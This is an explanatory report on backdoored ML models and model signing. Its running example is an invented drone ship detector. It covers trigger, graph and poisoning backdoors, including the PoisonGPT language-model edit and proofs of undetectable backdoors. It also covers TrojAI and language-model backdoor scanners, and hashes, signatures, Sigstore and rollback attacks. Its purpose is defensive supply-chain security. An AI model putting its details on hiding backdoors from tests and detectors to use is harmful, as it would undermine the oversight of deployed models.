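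The average scores obscure a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3% in the clean detector to 82.9% with the yellow-square backdoor and 76.3% with the bomb backdoor. A tester who had the clean detector's score for each type of sign might have questioned the drop, but someone who received only the backdoored detector would have had nothing to compare it with.

An attacker can also edit the weights of a finished model. This generally takes far fewer examples than retraining, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). TrojAI was a research program on backdoors, or "trojans" in its terminology, at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency.

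### Backdoors in the computation graph

An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the graph of operations that formats such as ONNX store. HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024) announced ShadowLogic, a technique for adding operations that detect a trigger and then change the output. The original weights don't change, and the file needs none of the malicious code that a pickle scanner looks for.

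HiddenLayer demonstrated the ShadowLogic backdoor on an image classifier, a small language model and the YOLO object detector. The altered YOLO model stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was also in view, and otherwise performed as before. An attacker could trigger this with an ordinary cup, without using a special sticker or altering the image. *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025) reports that such a backdoor remains when engineers convert or modify the model.

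HiddenLayer considers graph backdoors harder to detect than ordinary software backdoors. Reese and colleagues, by contrast, left them out of TrojAI because a buyer can compare a model's structure with the published design and ask about any difference. Both views are reasonable, since the comparison is easy only for someone who has the expected design and checks the model against it.

The ship detector's safetensors file has no graph, but the ONNX copy that an engineer makes for the drone does. If the engineer listed the operations she expects, an extra branch from the input to the output would stand out. A crew that only loads and runs the model would not see the branch.

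### "Acceptance testing would catch it"

Acceptance testing, the tests a model must pass before anyone fields it, may not be enough to catch a substituted model. People who rely on it reason that a different model gives different answers, so a test that measures answers will reveal a substitute.

Test results apply only to the file that the testers ran. If the test team finishes on Monday and someone swaps the file on Wednesday, the drone receives a file that the team never tested. Testing could detect the swap only if someone repeated the tests on the delivered file.

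Repeated tests help only if they include inputs on which the two models differ. Suppose a fraction f of possible test images contains the trigger, and the team draws n images independently. The chance that none of them contains it is:

chance of missing the trigger = (1 − f)ⁿ

If one image in 10,000 contains the trigger and the team runs 5,000 tests, the chance is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%.

| Share of images with the trigger | Chance that 5,000 tests all miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including it |
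|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 61% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | about 300,000 |
| None | 100% | No number is enough |

The bottom row is the most realistic case for a deliberate attack, because an attacker who chooses the trigger can pick a marking that no boat in the test images carries.

The formula also overstates the testers' chance of finding the backdoor, for two reasons. First, test images are rarely independent. If the 5,000 images are video frames of only 50 different boats, and one boat in 10,000 carries the marking, the chance that none of them carries it is 0.9999⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Second, a test that includes the trigger may still not reveal the backdoor. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes about 500 errors in 5,000 tests, and testers are unlikely to investigate one more.

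### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, a small French company called Mithril Security showed that an edited language model could score almost the same as the original on a benchmark. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person to set foot on the moon. The accuracy of the edited and original models differed by only 0.1% on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language.

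They uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". People downloaded it more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Huynh thought most of those people knew about the edit and wanted to study it.

PoisonGPT is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Huynh and Hardouin reported only one benchmark, ToxiGen, which was very unlikely to expose their edit because it doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing. A single question about Apollo 11 would have exposed it. The experiment does show that a good overall score is little evidence against a narrow change. A program office faces the same problem if it accepts a ship detector based on its average accuracy.

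### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tests would have caught PoisonGPT, but there are backdoors that no practical test can find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* for two settings that differ in how much the tester can see.

In the black-box setting, the tester can feed inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot look inside. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier, whatever training procedure produced it, and use a secret key to slightly change any input to get a chosen output. Without the key, no efficient method, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of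 the problem, can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

The backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer only when the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the private key can make. Finding the backdoor by trying more test images is therefore as hopeless as guessing a valid signature. Someone who can read the model's structure might still notice the signature check, because this construction is not designed to hide it.

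In the white-box setting, the tester also has the full description of the network and the training data. Here the proof covers a much narrower class of models, those trained with random Fourier features. Such a network has a single hidden layer with randomly chosen weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Under that assumption, no efficient method can tell the backdoored network from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

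The white-box proof does not cover the ship detector because the detector has many layers and training changes all of them. The black-box proof applies to its classifications in principle, so testing outputs alone can never certify that a classifier from an untrusted source has no backdoor. But the proof assumes the attacker can alter the input directly. Someone painting a hull has far less control over the pixels the drone's camera records through haze and spray, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make the backdoor tolerate some noise.

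### Removing a backdoor without finding it

One reply to these proofs is that a defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper considers two ways to do this. Further training might disrupt the backdoor, but the attacker can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't change it. The defender could also average the model's answers over many slightly noisy copies of each input. This blocks a backdoor whose trigger changes the input by less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

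*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. To avoid relying on an output that the attacker may have corrupted, the method runs the model on other, randomly chosen inputs and works out the answer from those results.

They illustrate this with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the defender picks a random number, say 7, and asks for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then for the sum of the two results, 27 + 23 = 50. (Strictly, the numbers have to wrap around at a fixed maximum, like hours on a clock.) All three answers are right in about 61% of attempts, so the defender can soon find the correct sum by repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result. This also works against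 an attacker who has corrupted only the answer to 20 + 30.

This works because addition has a rule that connects one sum to many others. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks where the true answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or are given by a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. It also shows that some such assumption is necessary. No obvious rule gives the label of one ship photograph from the labels of randomly chosen others, so the method does not protect the drone at present.

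*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) places another limit on the pessimistic result. It considers attackers who plant a backdoor only by attaching false labels to training examples, as in the street-sign experiment. If training teaches a model to recognize the trigger, then the trigger can be learned from labeled examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the process and recover the trigger. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to recover.

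Kaneko's proof does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights or planted through the random numbers used in training. It also applies only if the defender already has examples containing the trigger. Investigators might have some after an incident, but a test team checking a newly delivered ship detector would have none.

### How well detectors find backdoors

Proofs describe the worst case, and many real backdoors are much easier to find. TrojAI ran the largest public tests of backdoor detection. Its research teams built detectors, and separate evaluators trained thousands of models with and without backdoors. The evaluators gave the teams some of these models to learn from and kept the rest on a closed server at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, where the detectors had to identify which models had backdoors.

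The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

Two approaches performed best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably changes the model's answers. It takes more computing but was arguably more successful. It reached AUCs of 0.96 and 0.93 in the two rounds on object detectors, which are the models most similar to the ship detector. In the other rounds, the best team's score ranged from 0.71 on network traffic to 1.00 on large language models, though one team scored as low as 0.61 on image classifiers.

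ODSCAN, a trigger-inversion tool for object detectors, averaged 94% accuracy on 594 models, about half of them backdoored. It took a few minutes per model, while older tools needed about 50 hours. That is fast enough for a program office to run something like it on every new version.

Reese and colleagues also report several weaknesses:

- Detectors often did poorly on models unlike those their builders had tuned them for. A change in training settings could be enough.
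- Clean models sometimes looked backdoored because they had learned a shortcut, such as linking cows with grass. An attacker can exploit a shortcut like this, but its presence does not mean that anyone tampered with the model.
- Large networks that do simple jobs gave backdoors more room to hide. A ship detector with 10 million weights and four labels may be such a network.
- No method could guarantee that it had fully removed a backdoor.

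Detectors may also miss backdoors that work only some of the time. Such a backdoor could still be useful to an attacker who gets repeated chances, such as a smuggler whose boat passes the same drone every week. Four teams had perfect scores on language models whose backdoors worked in more than 95% of attempts. When the evaluators ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result fell to roughly the level of guessing. The evidence is mixed, however, because in an earlier round on smaller language models, weaker backdoors lowered the AUC by less than 0.05 for most detectors.

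Work from 2026 mostly concerns language models and tests few clean ones, so its false-alarm rates are uncertain. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. Microsoft's scanner mainly looks for fixed triggers and may miss ones that depend on context.

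*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the way further training changes a model's weights. Its method caught every backdoored model, but at first it also flagged two of six clean ones, which had learned in smaller steps than the others. After a correction for the size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner, tested on only eight models, that rated clean models "suspicious" when it had no reference model to compare them with.

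Searching for a trigger using only a model's outputs is slow. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six language models by repeatedly feeding their answers back as new prompts. This method found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt, and raised two false alarms in 1,185 attempts on clean models.

These tools try to detect whether a model has a backdoor, which a program needs to know before it approves version 7. Checking later for a substitute is easier, because the program can compare the model with the approved one. Reese and colleagues found that having the source model made even backdoor detection much easier.

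### Checks on the drone

Armed forces publish little about what they test after delivery, so what follows is reasoning about the invented drone. Its crew could run a recorded-output check. The test team would run the approved model on a fixed set of images and save the outputs. The drone would later run its installed model on the same images and compare the results with the saved outputs. At ten images per second, 200 images would take 20 seconds, and the drone would not need a network connection.

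The check should compare raw confidence scores as well as final detections. Version 7 might give a boat a score of 0.83, and version 5 a score of 0.79. Both versions would label it a patrol boat, so only the scores would reveal the swap. Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the team should record the outputs on the same type of computer as the drone's, using the converted file, and allow a small tolerance.

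| Substitute | Outputs on the recorded images | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worse model | Many different detections | Yes |
| Version 5 | Mostly the same detections, different scores | Yes, if it compares scores |
| Version 7 retrained with a backdoor | Mostly the same detections, slightly different scores | Probably, if the tolerance is tight |
| Version 7 with two labels swapped | Same scores, different names | Yes, if both types of boat appear and the record includes their names |
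| Version 7 with a backdoor in its graph | Identical unless an image contains the trigger | No |

A few well-chosen images are more useful than many random ones. One fishing boat and one patrol boat are enough to expose swapped labels. A boat that normally scores 0.8 would reveal that someone had raised the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. Unlike a comparison of files, the check also tests how the camera software scales images and how the drone's processor runs the model, provided the test images go through the same steps as live video.

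The saved outputs, like the approved digests, should be stored where nobody who can replace the model can change them. The comparison should also run in a separate program from the one that loads the model, because malicious code in a model file could report a false match.

Another option is to filter the drone's live images for signs of a trigger. In a TrojAI test on street-sign classifiers, one method compared the network's internal activity on each image with its activity on 300 clean images, then corrected the result. Only 7% of the attacks still worked, and the classifiers kept nearly all their accuracy on ordinary images. The method was trained on models whose triggers were small patches, so it might do worse against a trigger like the person and the cup.

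Recorded outputs are least useful against an attacker who copies version 7 and adds a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger. HiddenLayer's graph backdoors leave ordinary outputs unchanged, and the black-box proof implies that no practical choice of test images would reveal some backdoors. Adding the backdoor still changes the file, so its digest would no longer match the approved one.

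## What hashes and signatures prove

Hash functions let the drone quickly compare its files with the approved ones, and digital signatures let it check who approved them. When these tools fail, it is usually because people signed the wrong file, accepted the wrong key, or checked at the wrong time, rather than because the mathematics was flawed.

### What a digest guarantees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a digest of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The ship detector's 40-megabyte weights file and its four-line label list both get a 64-character digest. Changing one bit of either file changes about half the bits of its digest, in no predictable pattern.

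There are far more possible files than digests, so some different files must share one. A good hash function makes such pairs infeasible to find. Cryptographers distinguish two ways of looking for them:

- In a second-preimage attack, the attacker starts with an existing file and looks for a different one with the same digest.
- In a collision attack, the attacker looks for any two different files with the same digest, and is free to choose both.

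Collisions are much easier to find, for the same reason that shared birthdays are common. In a group of 23 people, there is a slightly better than even chance that two share a birthday. Someone looking for a person who shares their own birthday would have to meet about 253 people to have the same chance.

For a digest of n bits, trial and error takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find a second preimage but only about 2ⁿᐟ² to find a collision. With SHA-256, even a collision would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second.

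MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, no longer resists collision attacks. Researchers published the first MD5 collisions in 2004, and an ordinary laptop can now produce one in seconds. MD5 resists second-preimage attacks much better, so some engineers still consider it good enough for checking files.

Whether an MD5 digest protects a model file depends on who the attacker is. An outsider who replaces a stored model has to match the existing file's digest, which requires a second preimage. A dishonest supplier makes both files and so needs only a collision. A contractor could prepare two detectors with the same MD5 digest, send the good one to the test team and later deliver the other, and every digest comparison would pass. To make the digests match, the contractor would add computed bytes to each file. A reviewer might notice these bytes in a text file, but probably not among 10 million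 weights.

The makers of Flame, surveillance software discovered in 2012, used an MD5 collision to forge a certificate, so that Windows computers accepted their code as a genuine Microsoft update. A collision for SHA-1, the usual replacement for MD5, has been public since 2017. Digests from these older algorithms are still easy to find. The download page for Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, a tool for signing models, lists an MD5 digest next to the SHA-256 one. A program that takes models from contractors should ignore the MD5 value.

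### A digest stored beside the file

If the registry keeps version 7's digest in a text file in the same folder as the weights, anyone who can write to that folder can replace the weights, compute the new digest and overwrite the text file. This takes seconds and requires no secret, and the drone's check will still pass. A digest stored this way can reveal a damaged download, but not a deliberate replacement by someone with write access.

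Even if nobody has tampered with a recorded hash, it shows only that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded it, not that they were the right bytes to begin with (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*).

Printing the approved digest in the approval letter keeps it out of an attacker's reach and lets a technician compare it by eye. This works for one drone and one model but becomes tedious with 50 drones and a new version every month.

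Signing the digest solves that problem, because a signed digest can travel in the same folder as the model. The drone then needs a trustworthy copy of the signer's public key. That key stays the same between model versions, so technicians can install it once, at the depot.

### The ship detector's signed manifest

A manifest for version 7 needs one line per file. The digests here are invented and shortened:

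| File | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| `weights.safetensors` | `9c41…e07a` |
| `config.json` | `3f8d…51bc` |
| `labels.txt` | `b206…7d19` |

The official who approves version 7 signs this list, the manifest. The signing program computes a digest of the manifest and combines it with the official's private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made for that manifest with that private key, but cannot use the public key to sign anything. The manifest is only a few hundred bytes long, but the digests in it can be used to detect a change to any bit of the three files.

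To verify the model, the drone checks the signature on the manifest, then computes the digests of its own files and compares them with the list.

| What someone does | Does verification catch it? |
|---|---|
| Alters one weight | Yes, the weights digest differs |
| Swaps two labels, or raises the confidence threshold | Yes, the digest of that file differs |
| Deletes the configuration file | Yes, a listed file is missing |
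| Adds a Python file | Only if the drone refuses unlisted files |
| Alters a file and corrects the manifest to match | Yes, the signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Alters a file and signs a new manifest with another key | Only if the drone insists on the official's key |
| Puts back version 5 with its own signed manifest | No |
| Trains a backdoor into version 7 before the official signs | No |

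Signing each file separately would be weaker because people could mix and match signed files, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. For example, someone could pair version 7's weights with an older label list that has the labels in a different order, and every signature would still be valid.

The added Python file matters because malicious models on public hubs have often carried their code in such files. Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log of the main open-source tool for signing models, describes an option to ignore files in the folder that are missing from the manifest. This option is convenient when a hub adds a harmless description file, but it should stay off on a drone.

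### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A program could design its own manifest, but then every contractor would need special software to read it. In June 2025 OpenSSF published a common format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works with any type of model file and follows the same plan as the ship detector's manifest:

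1. The signing program computes a digest of each file. It can split a very large file into pieces and hash them in parallel.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a statement, using an existing format called in-toto.
3. It signs the statement and places the statement and signature together in an envelope.
4. It adds the material needed to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as a separate file called a bundle. The model files do not change.
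5. The person or program receiving the model checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
6. The receiving program recomputes the digests of the files on disk. The model passes only if all of them match the statement.

In Red Hat's demonstration, the company's engineers signed an IBM language model and verified the signature, then deleted `config.json` and ran the verification again. The second verification failed with a signature mismatch, although the weights were intact.

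Anyone can sign a model with their own key, so a valid signature gives very little assurance without a check that it came from the expected signer. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to check for a particular email address, confirmed by IBM's own login service. The ship detector's installer would likewise need the approving official's identity in its fixed settings. If it read the identity from the model's folder, an attacker could supply both the signed model and the identity to check it against.

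### Keys, certificates and short-lived identities

OMS lets the user choose the type of key. The simplest is a plain key pair, where the official keeps the private key and each drone has a copy of the public key. A plain key doesn't contain its owner's name or an expiry date, so the program has to keep those records itself and visit every drone to replace the key.

A certificate is a statement, signed by an organization called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named person or office. It has an expiry date. If the drone trusts the authority, the program can give a new official a certificate without changing anything on the drone. The program also has to tell the drone when a certificate is no longer valid, which is called revocation.

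Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived keys, and its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models. The signer logs in through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the account to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, long enough to sign one model, after which the signer can throw the key away. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. The signature bundle includes proof of the log entry, so a verifier can later confirm that the model was signed while the certificate was valid.

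The log makes misuse visible but does not prevent it. If an insider signs a model as the approving official, the entry appears under the official's name, where the official can find it. The log is useful only if signers check it, and Red Hat says they should watch it for their own identity.

| Option | What the drone has to trust | What an attacker needs to sign as the official | Main difficulty in defense |
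|---|---|---|---|
| Plain key | One public key | The private key | Replacing the key means visiting each drone |
| Organization's certificates | The organization's certificate authority | The private key, or control of the authority | Drones have to learn about revocations |
| Public Sigstore | Sigstore's keys and the official's login service | The official's login | Signing needs the internet and leaves a public record |
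| Private Sigstore | The same, but run by the program | The official's login | Someone has to run it, and fewer people watch its log |

A login is unreliable if someone else can claim the name it depends on. In October 2026, Zorz (2026) reported in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that anyone who claimed an abandoned project name on GitHub could publish new versions of more than 1,500 JavaScript packages. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the npm package registry had tied its trust to a project's name instead of its permanent number. Deleted Hugging Face accounts create the same weakness. A defense program should accept only identities from a login service that it controls.

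Sigstore has also had a serious flaw. *No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on December 3, 2026, reports that Sigstore accepted a degenerate public key for which one fixed signature was valid for every message. Combined with the way Sigstore handled timestamps, this let someone who had stolen a single login token keep signing indefinitely with a certificate meant to last ten minutes. Chainguard reported the flaw on November 22, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, though isolated networks will get them later.

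### Which hubs sign models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has used OMS to sign all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. The catalog marks them with a "Signed" badge.

Elsewhere, signing is at an earlier stage. IBM signs its Granite language models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle, Google's model hub, as another adopter, but describes its work as an experiment with a prototype. The prototype signs each model automatically at upload, using the uploader's identity. Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face, or any figures for defense registries.

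Signing a model at upload is convenient, but *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises signing as soon as possible after training, because an insider could alter the model before it reaches the hub. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them. The ship detector's contractor could sign on the training server, and the official could add a second signature after the tests.

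CoSAI's claim that signing completely removes the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is true only for users who learn the signer's identity from somewhere other than the hub. NVIDIA tells users to download the model, its signature and the verification certificate from NGC. An intruder in control of NGC could replace all three, and users would still see "Verification succeeded" unless they checked the signature against a certificate they had saved earlier.

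### "It is signed, so it is safe"

A signature shows that the holder of a key signed certain bytes. People often assume it proves more than that, especially when a website displays it as a badge.

An honest official can unknowingly sign a bad model. If the contractor's training images contained a backdoor and the tests missed it, version 7 will still have a valid signature. In a similar case in December 2024, attackers got malicious code into software releases from Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO object detectors. Nesbitt recounts that the company's own release process produced the first bad releases, with valid signed records. The attackers used a stolen token to upload a later batch, which had no such records. This difference helped investigators work out what had happened, but it would not have protected anyone who installed the first batch.

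The main remedy is to scan the files, run acceptance tests and search for backdoors before signing. It also helps to limit each signature to a specific claim. The contractor can sign a statement that these files came out of training, the test team can sign the files' test score, and the official can sign the approval for daytime harbor surveillance. If the drone requires all three signatures, an attacker with only one key cannot get a substitute accepted. None of this exposes a contractor who planted a backdoor, although the signature would identify the contractor afterwards.

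A signature does not make a pickle file safe to load. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle as an example of a rule an organization can enforce alongside signature checks. The drone should apply such rules and verify the signature before any program loads the file.

### Stolen and guessable keys

Someone who steals the official's private key can approve any model, and the drone cannot distinguish the thief's approval from the official's. An attacker may not need to break into anything to get the key if it can be guessed. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, a certificate authority, were guessable, including two for certificates used to sign software.

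*Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains why eMudhra's private keys were easy to recover. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a number *d*, and the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on a curve. Working back from the public key to *d* is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number, since there are about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. eMudhra's eight private keys were all below 256, and one was 4. Helme recovered all eight on a laptop in under a second by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on.

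The certificates passed every structural check for about 17 months because a public key made from the number 4 looks like any other. Nobody can now tell whether an attacker noticed first. A program office would not find such a fault by inspecting its paperwork, but it can require keys from tested hardware and check them against obvious weak values itself.

Requiring two signatures from people in different organizations limits the damage from one stolen key. Restricting each key to a narrow use also limits the damage, because a key for ship detectors then cannot be used to approve a model for a missile.

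If a thief had the signing key from March onwards, the program can safely keep accepting signatures from before March only if a log or timestamping service independently recorded when each one was made, because someone with a plain key can write any date on a signature. Without those records, the program has to stop trusting the key altogether, sign the genuine models again with a new one, and get the new public key to every drone.

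### Checks that do not run

The easiest way to defeat a signature may be to delete it. Some installation scripts verify a signature if they find one and install the model anyway if they don't, often because older models were never signed. If an attacker removes `model.sig` from the folder, these scripts install the model as unsigned. The installer should treat a missing signature as an invalid one. If the program still uses unsigned models, an official should sign them before the stricter rule takes effect.

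A verifier can also report the wrong result. In version 1.0 of the model-signing tool, the command-line program could print that verification had passed even after detecting an invalid signature. It also returned a success exit code, so an automated installer would have gone ahead. The developers fixed this in version 1.0.1.

A test with valid models would never have exposed that bug. The ship detector's team should regularly test its installer with models it should reject, such as an unsigned copy, a copy with two labels swapped, and one signed with an unknown key. An engineer can prepare these in an afternoon and repeat the test after every software update.

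A check also can't detect changes made after it runs. Suppose a technician verifies version 7 when the drone downloads it in port, and the drone then loads the model from its disk at every start without verifying it again. If someone alters the file a week later, the drone will load the altered version. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The custom-code check in Hugging Face's diffusers library had the same kind of gap.

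*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model's signature at upload, at deployment and whenever another project builds on the model. CoSAI adds that the ideal time to check is just before a program loads the model into memory.

Even then, if a loader checks the file and then reopens it to load the model, the file could be changed in between. To prevent this, the drone's software can read the file into memory once, hash those bytes and build the model from them. This is easy with a 40-megabyte file. A safetensors loader that maps the file from disk would bring the problem back, because it reads the weights only as it needs them, after the check. For language models too large to copy into memory, some operating systems can check each block of a file against a trusted digest as they read it.

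The program that does the checking needs protection as well. An attacker who can rewrite the drone's loader can remove the check, so the drone should also verify its own software when it starts.

### An old version with a valid signature

Version 5, the withdrawn model, still has its signature, and the official cannot cancel that signature on every copy. Someone could therefore carry out a rollback attack by putting version 5 back on the drone with its original manifest, and the model would pass every check described so far.

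Signing the drone's list of currently approved versions is not enough to stop an attacker from restoring an old model, because the attacker could restore the old signed list along with it.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for software updates that deals with this. Nesbitt describes how it divides the work among four roles, each with its own keys:

- Root: its keys determine which keys are valid for the other roles. They stay offline, and changing them takes several keyholders.
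- Targets: lists the approved files and their digests.
- Snapshot: records which version of the lists is current.
- Timestamp: confirms, for a short period, that the snapshot is the latest one. Only this key has to be on a connected server.

For the ship detector, the official withdraws version 5 by signing a new targets list, number 12, that contains only version 7. A drone that has received list 12 will reject list 11, because list numbers may only go up. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the official can return to version 7 by signing a higher-numbered list, 14, that contains version 7.

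An attacker might instead keep list 12 from reaching the drone, in what is called a freeze attack. The drone would notice when its last timestamp expired and no new one arrived. An attacker who stole the timestamp key could prolong the freeze until the other lists expired, but could not add a model or change a digest. That would require the targets key, which the official can keep in a safe.

TUF requires the drone to store the highest list number it has seen. If that number is stored in an ordinary file, restoring the drone's disk from an old backup resets it and makes version 5 acceptable again. A hardware counter that can only increase would prevent this. OMS has no comparable protection, so a program that adopts it still needs TUF or something like it to track current approvals.

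### Verification without a network

The drone can compute digests and check signatures made with a plain key or a certificate without a connection, using only what is on board. Sigstore signatures can also be checked offline if the drone already has Sigstore's public keys, because the bundle includes the certificate and the proof from the log.

Someone has to install those first keys by a trustworthy route. Red Hat's tool lets an organization set up a private Sigstore service and get later key changes through TUF. To start, an administrator registers one file of root keys by hand. On an isolated network, that file would arrive on a drive, and a technician should compare its digest with a copy of the digest that arrived separately, such as on paper.

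A drone needs a reliable clock to check expiry dates. If its clock resets to 2020 after a flat battery, the drone may reject valid certificates as not yet valid, or accept a list that expired years ago. The drone could refuse to install anything until its clock is later than the date on the last list it accepted.

The lack of a network connection affects revocation most. Helme notes that most software other than web browsers trusts a stored set of certificate authorities and does not check by default whether a certificate has been revoked. When eMudhra's certificates turned out to be worthless, browser makers blocked them within about a day, but this did not protect most other programs. A drone at sea would be unprotected even if its software did check, because it could not fetch the latest revocations.

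Short expiry dates are the usual substitute, but they would conflict with a 60-day mission at sea. If the list of approved models expires after 7 days, the drone will lose its detector for most of the voyage unless it ignores the expiry. If the list lasts 90 days, a model that the official withdraws on the second day could remain in use until the drone returns.

No signature scheme can avoid this, but the program can set different rules for installing a model and running one. An expired list could block new installations while letting the drone keep running the model it has already verified. Technicians would load a new list, along with any revocations, each time the drone came into port. A short radio message could carry an urgent withdrawal, since a signed list is only a few kilobytes long.

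### Defense certificates and keys in hardware

The US defense department runs its own certificate authorities, and its staff carry private keys on smart cards. OMS accepts certificates from any organization, so an official could in principle approve version 7 with a defense certificate. There seems to be no public account of a defense model registry that works this way.

If an official signs with a personal card, the drone has to verify that the signer held the right job on the day of approval. If the installer accepts only one official's name, it will reject the successor's signature. If it accepts every valid defense certificate, millions of people could approve a ship detector. A certificate issued to the approving office for this purpose avoids both problems, as long as the office records which person used it.

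A private key is harder to steal when it is kept in a smart card or a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for a server), which signs data without releasing the key. Malware on the official's computer cannot copy the key, but it may be able to make the device sign something else while the official is logged in. The model-signing tool supports such devices and can read the PIN from a file. This suits an automated pipeline, but it could also let an intruder on the server sign models. For final approval, a person should enter the PIN and compare the manifest's digest on a second screen.

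The tool's documented hardware option accepts only keys on three standard elliptic curves, so a card with RSA keys, another common type, would not work. The restriction also makes it harder to comply with the NSA's newer rules.

### Quantum-resistant signatures

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from an RSA or elliptic-curve public key. An attacker could then forge new approvals, though breaking a signature scheme does not expose old secrets as breaking encryption would. If a drone leaves the factory in 2027 with an elliptic-curve key fixed in its hardware and serves until 2042, that key has to resist the attacks possible by then.

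The NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0) sets out the replacements. It applies to national security systems, which include classified networks and weapons. For software and firmware it recommends two hash-based signature schemes, LMS and XMSS, and it also approves ML-DSA-87, a general-purpose scheme based on lattices. For digests it calls for SHA-384 or SHA-512. The main dates in the NSA's guidance, as updated in December 2024, are these:

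| Date | Requirement, unless the NSA makes an exception |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Software and firmware signing should support and prefer CNSA 2.0 |
| January 1, 2027 | Newly acquired equipment must comply |
| 2030 | Software and firmware signing must use only CNSA 2.0 |
| End of 2030 | Owners must phase out equipment that cannot support it |
| End of 2031 | Use of CNSA 2.0 becomes mandatory |

The timetable covers software and firmware in general. A model file loaded into a weapon's computer is similar enough to these that a program office should assume the dates apply to it.

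The dates may now be too late. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography now in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA separately told operators and vendors of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. Rumors had already spread that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Experts interviewed by Geller for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised moving quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the government's call, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

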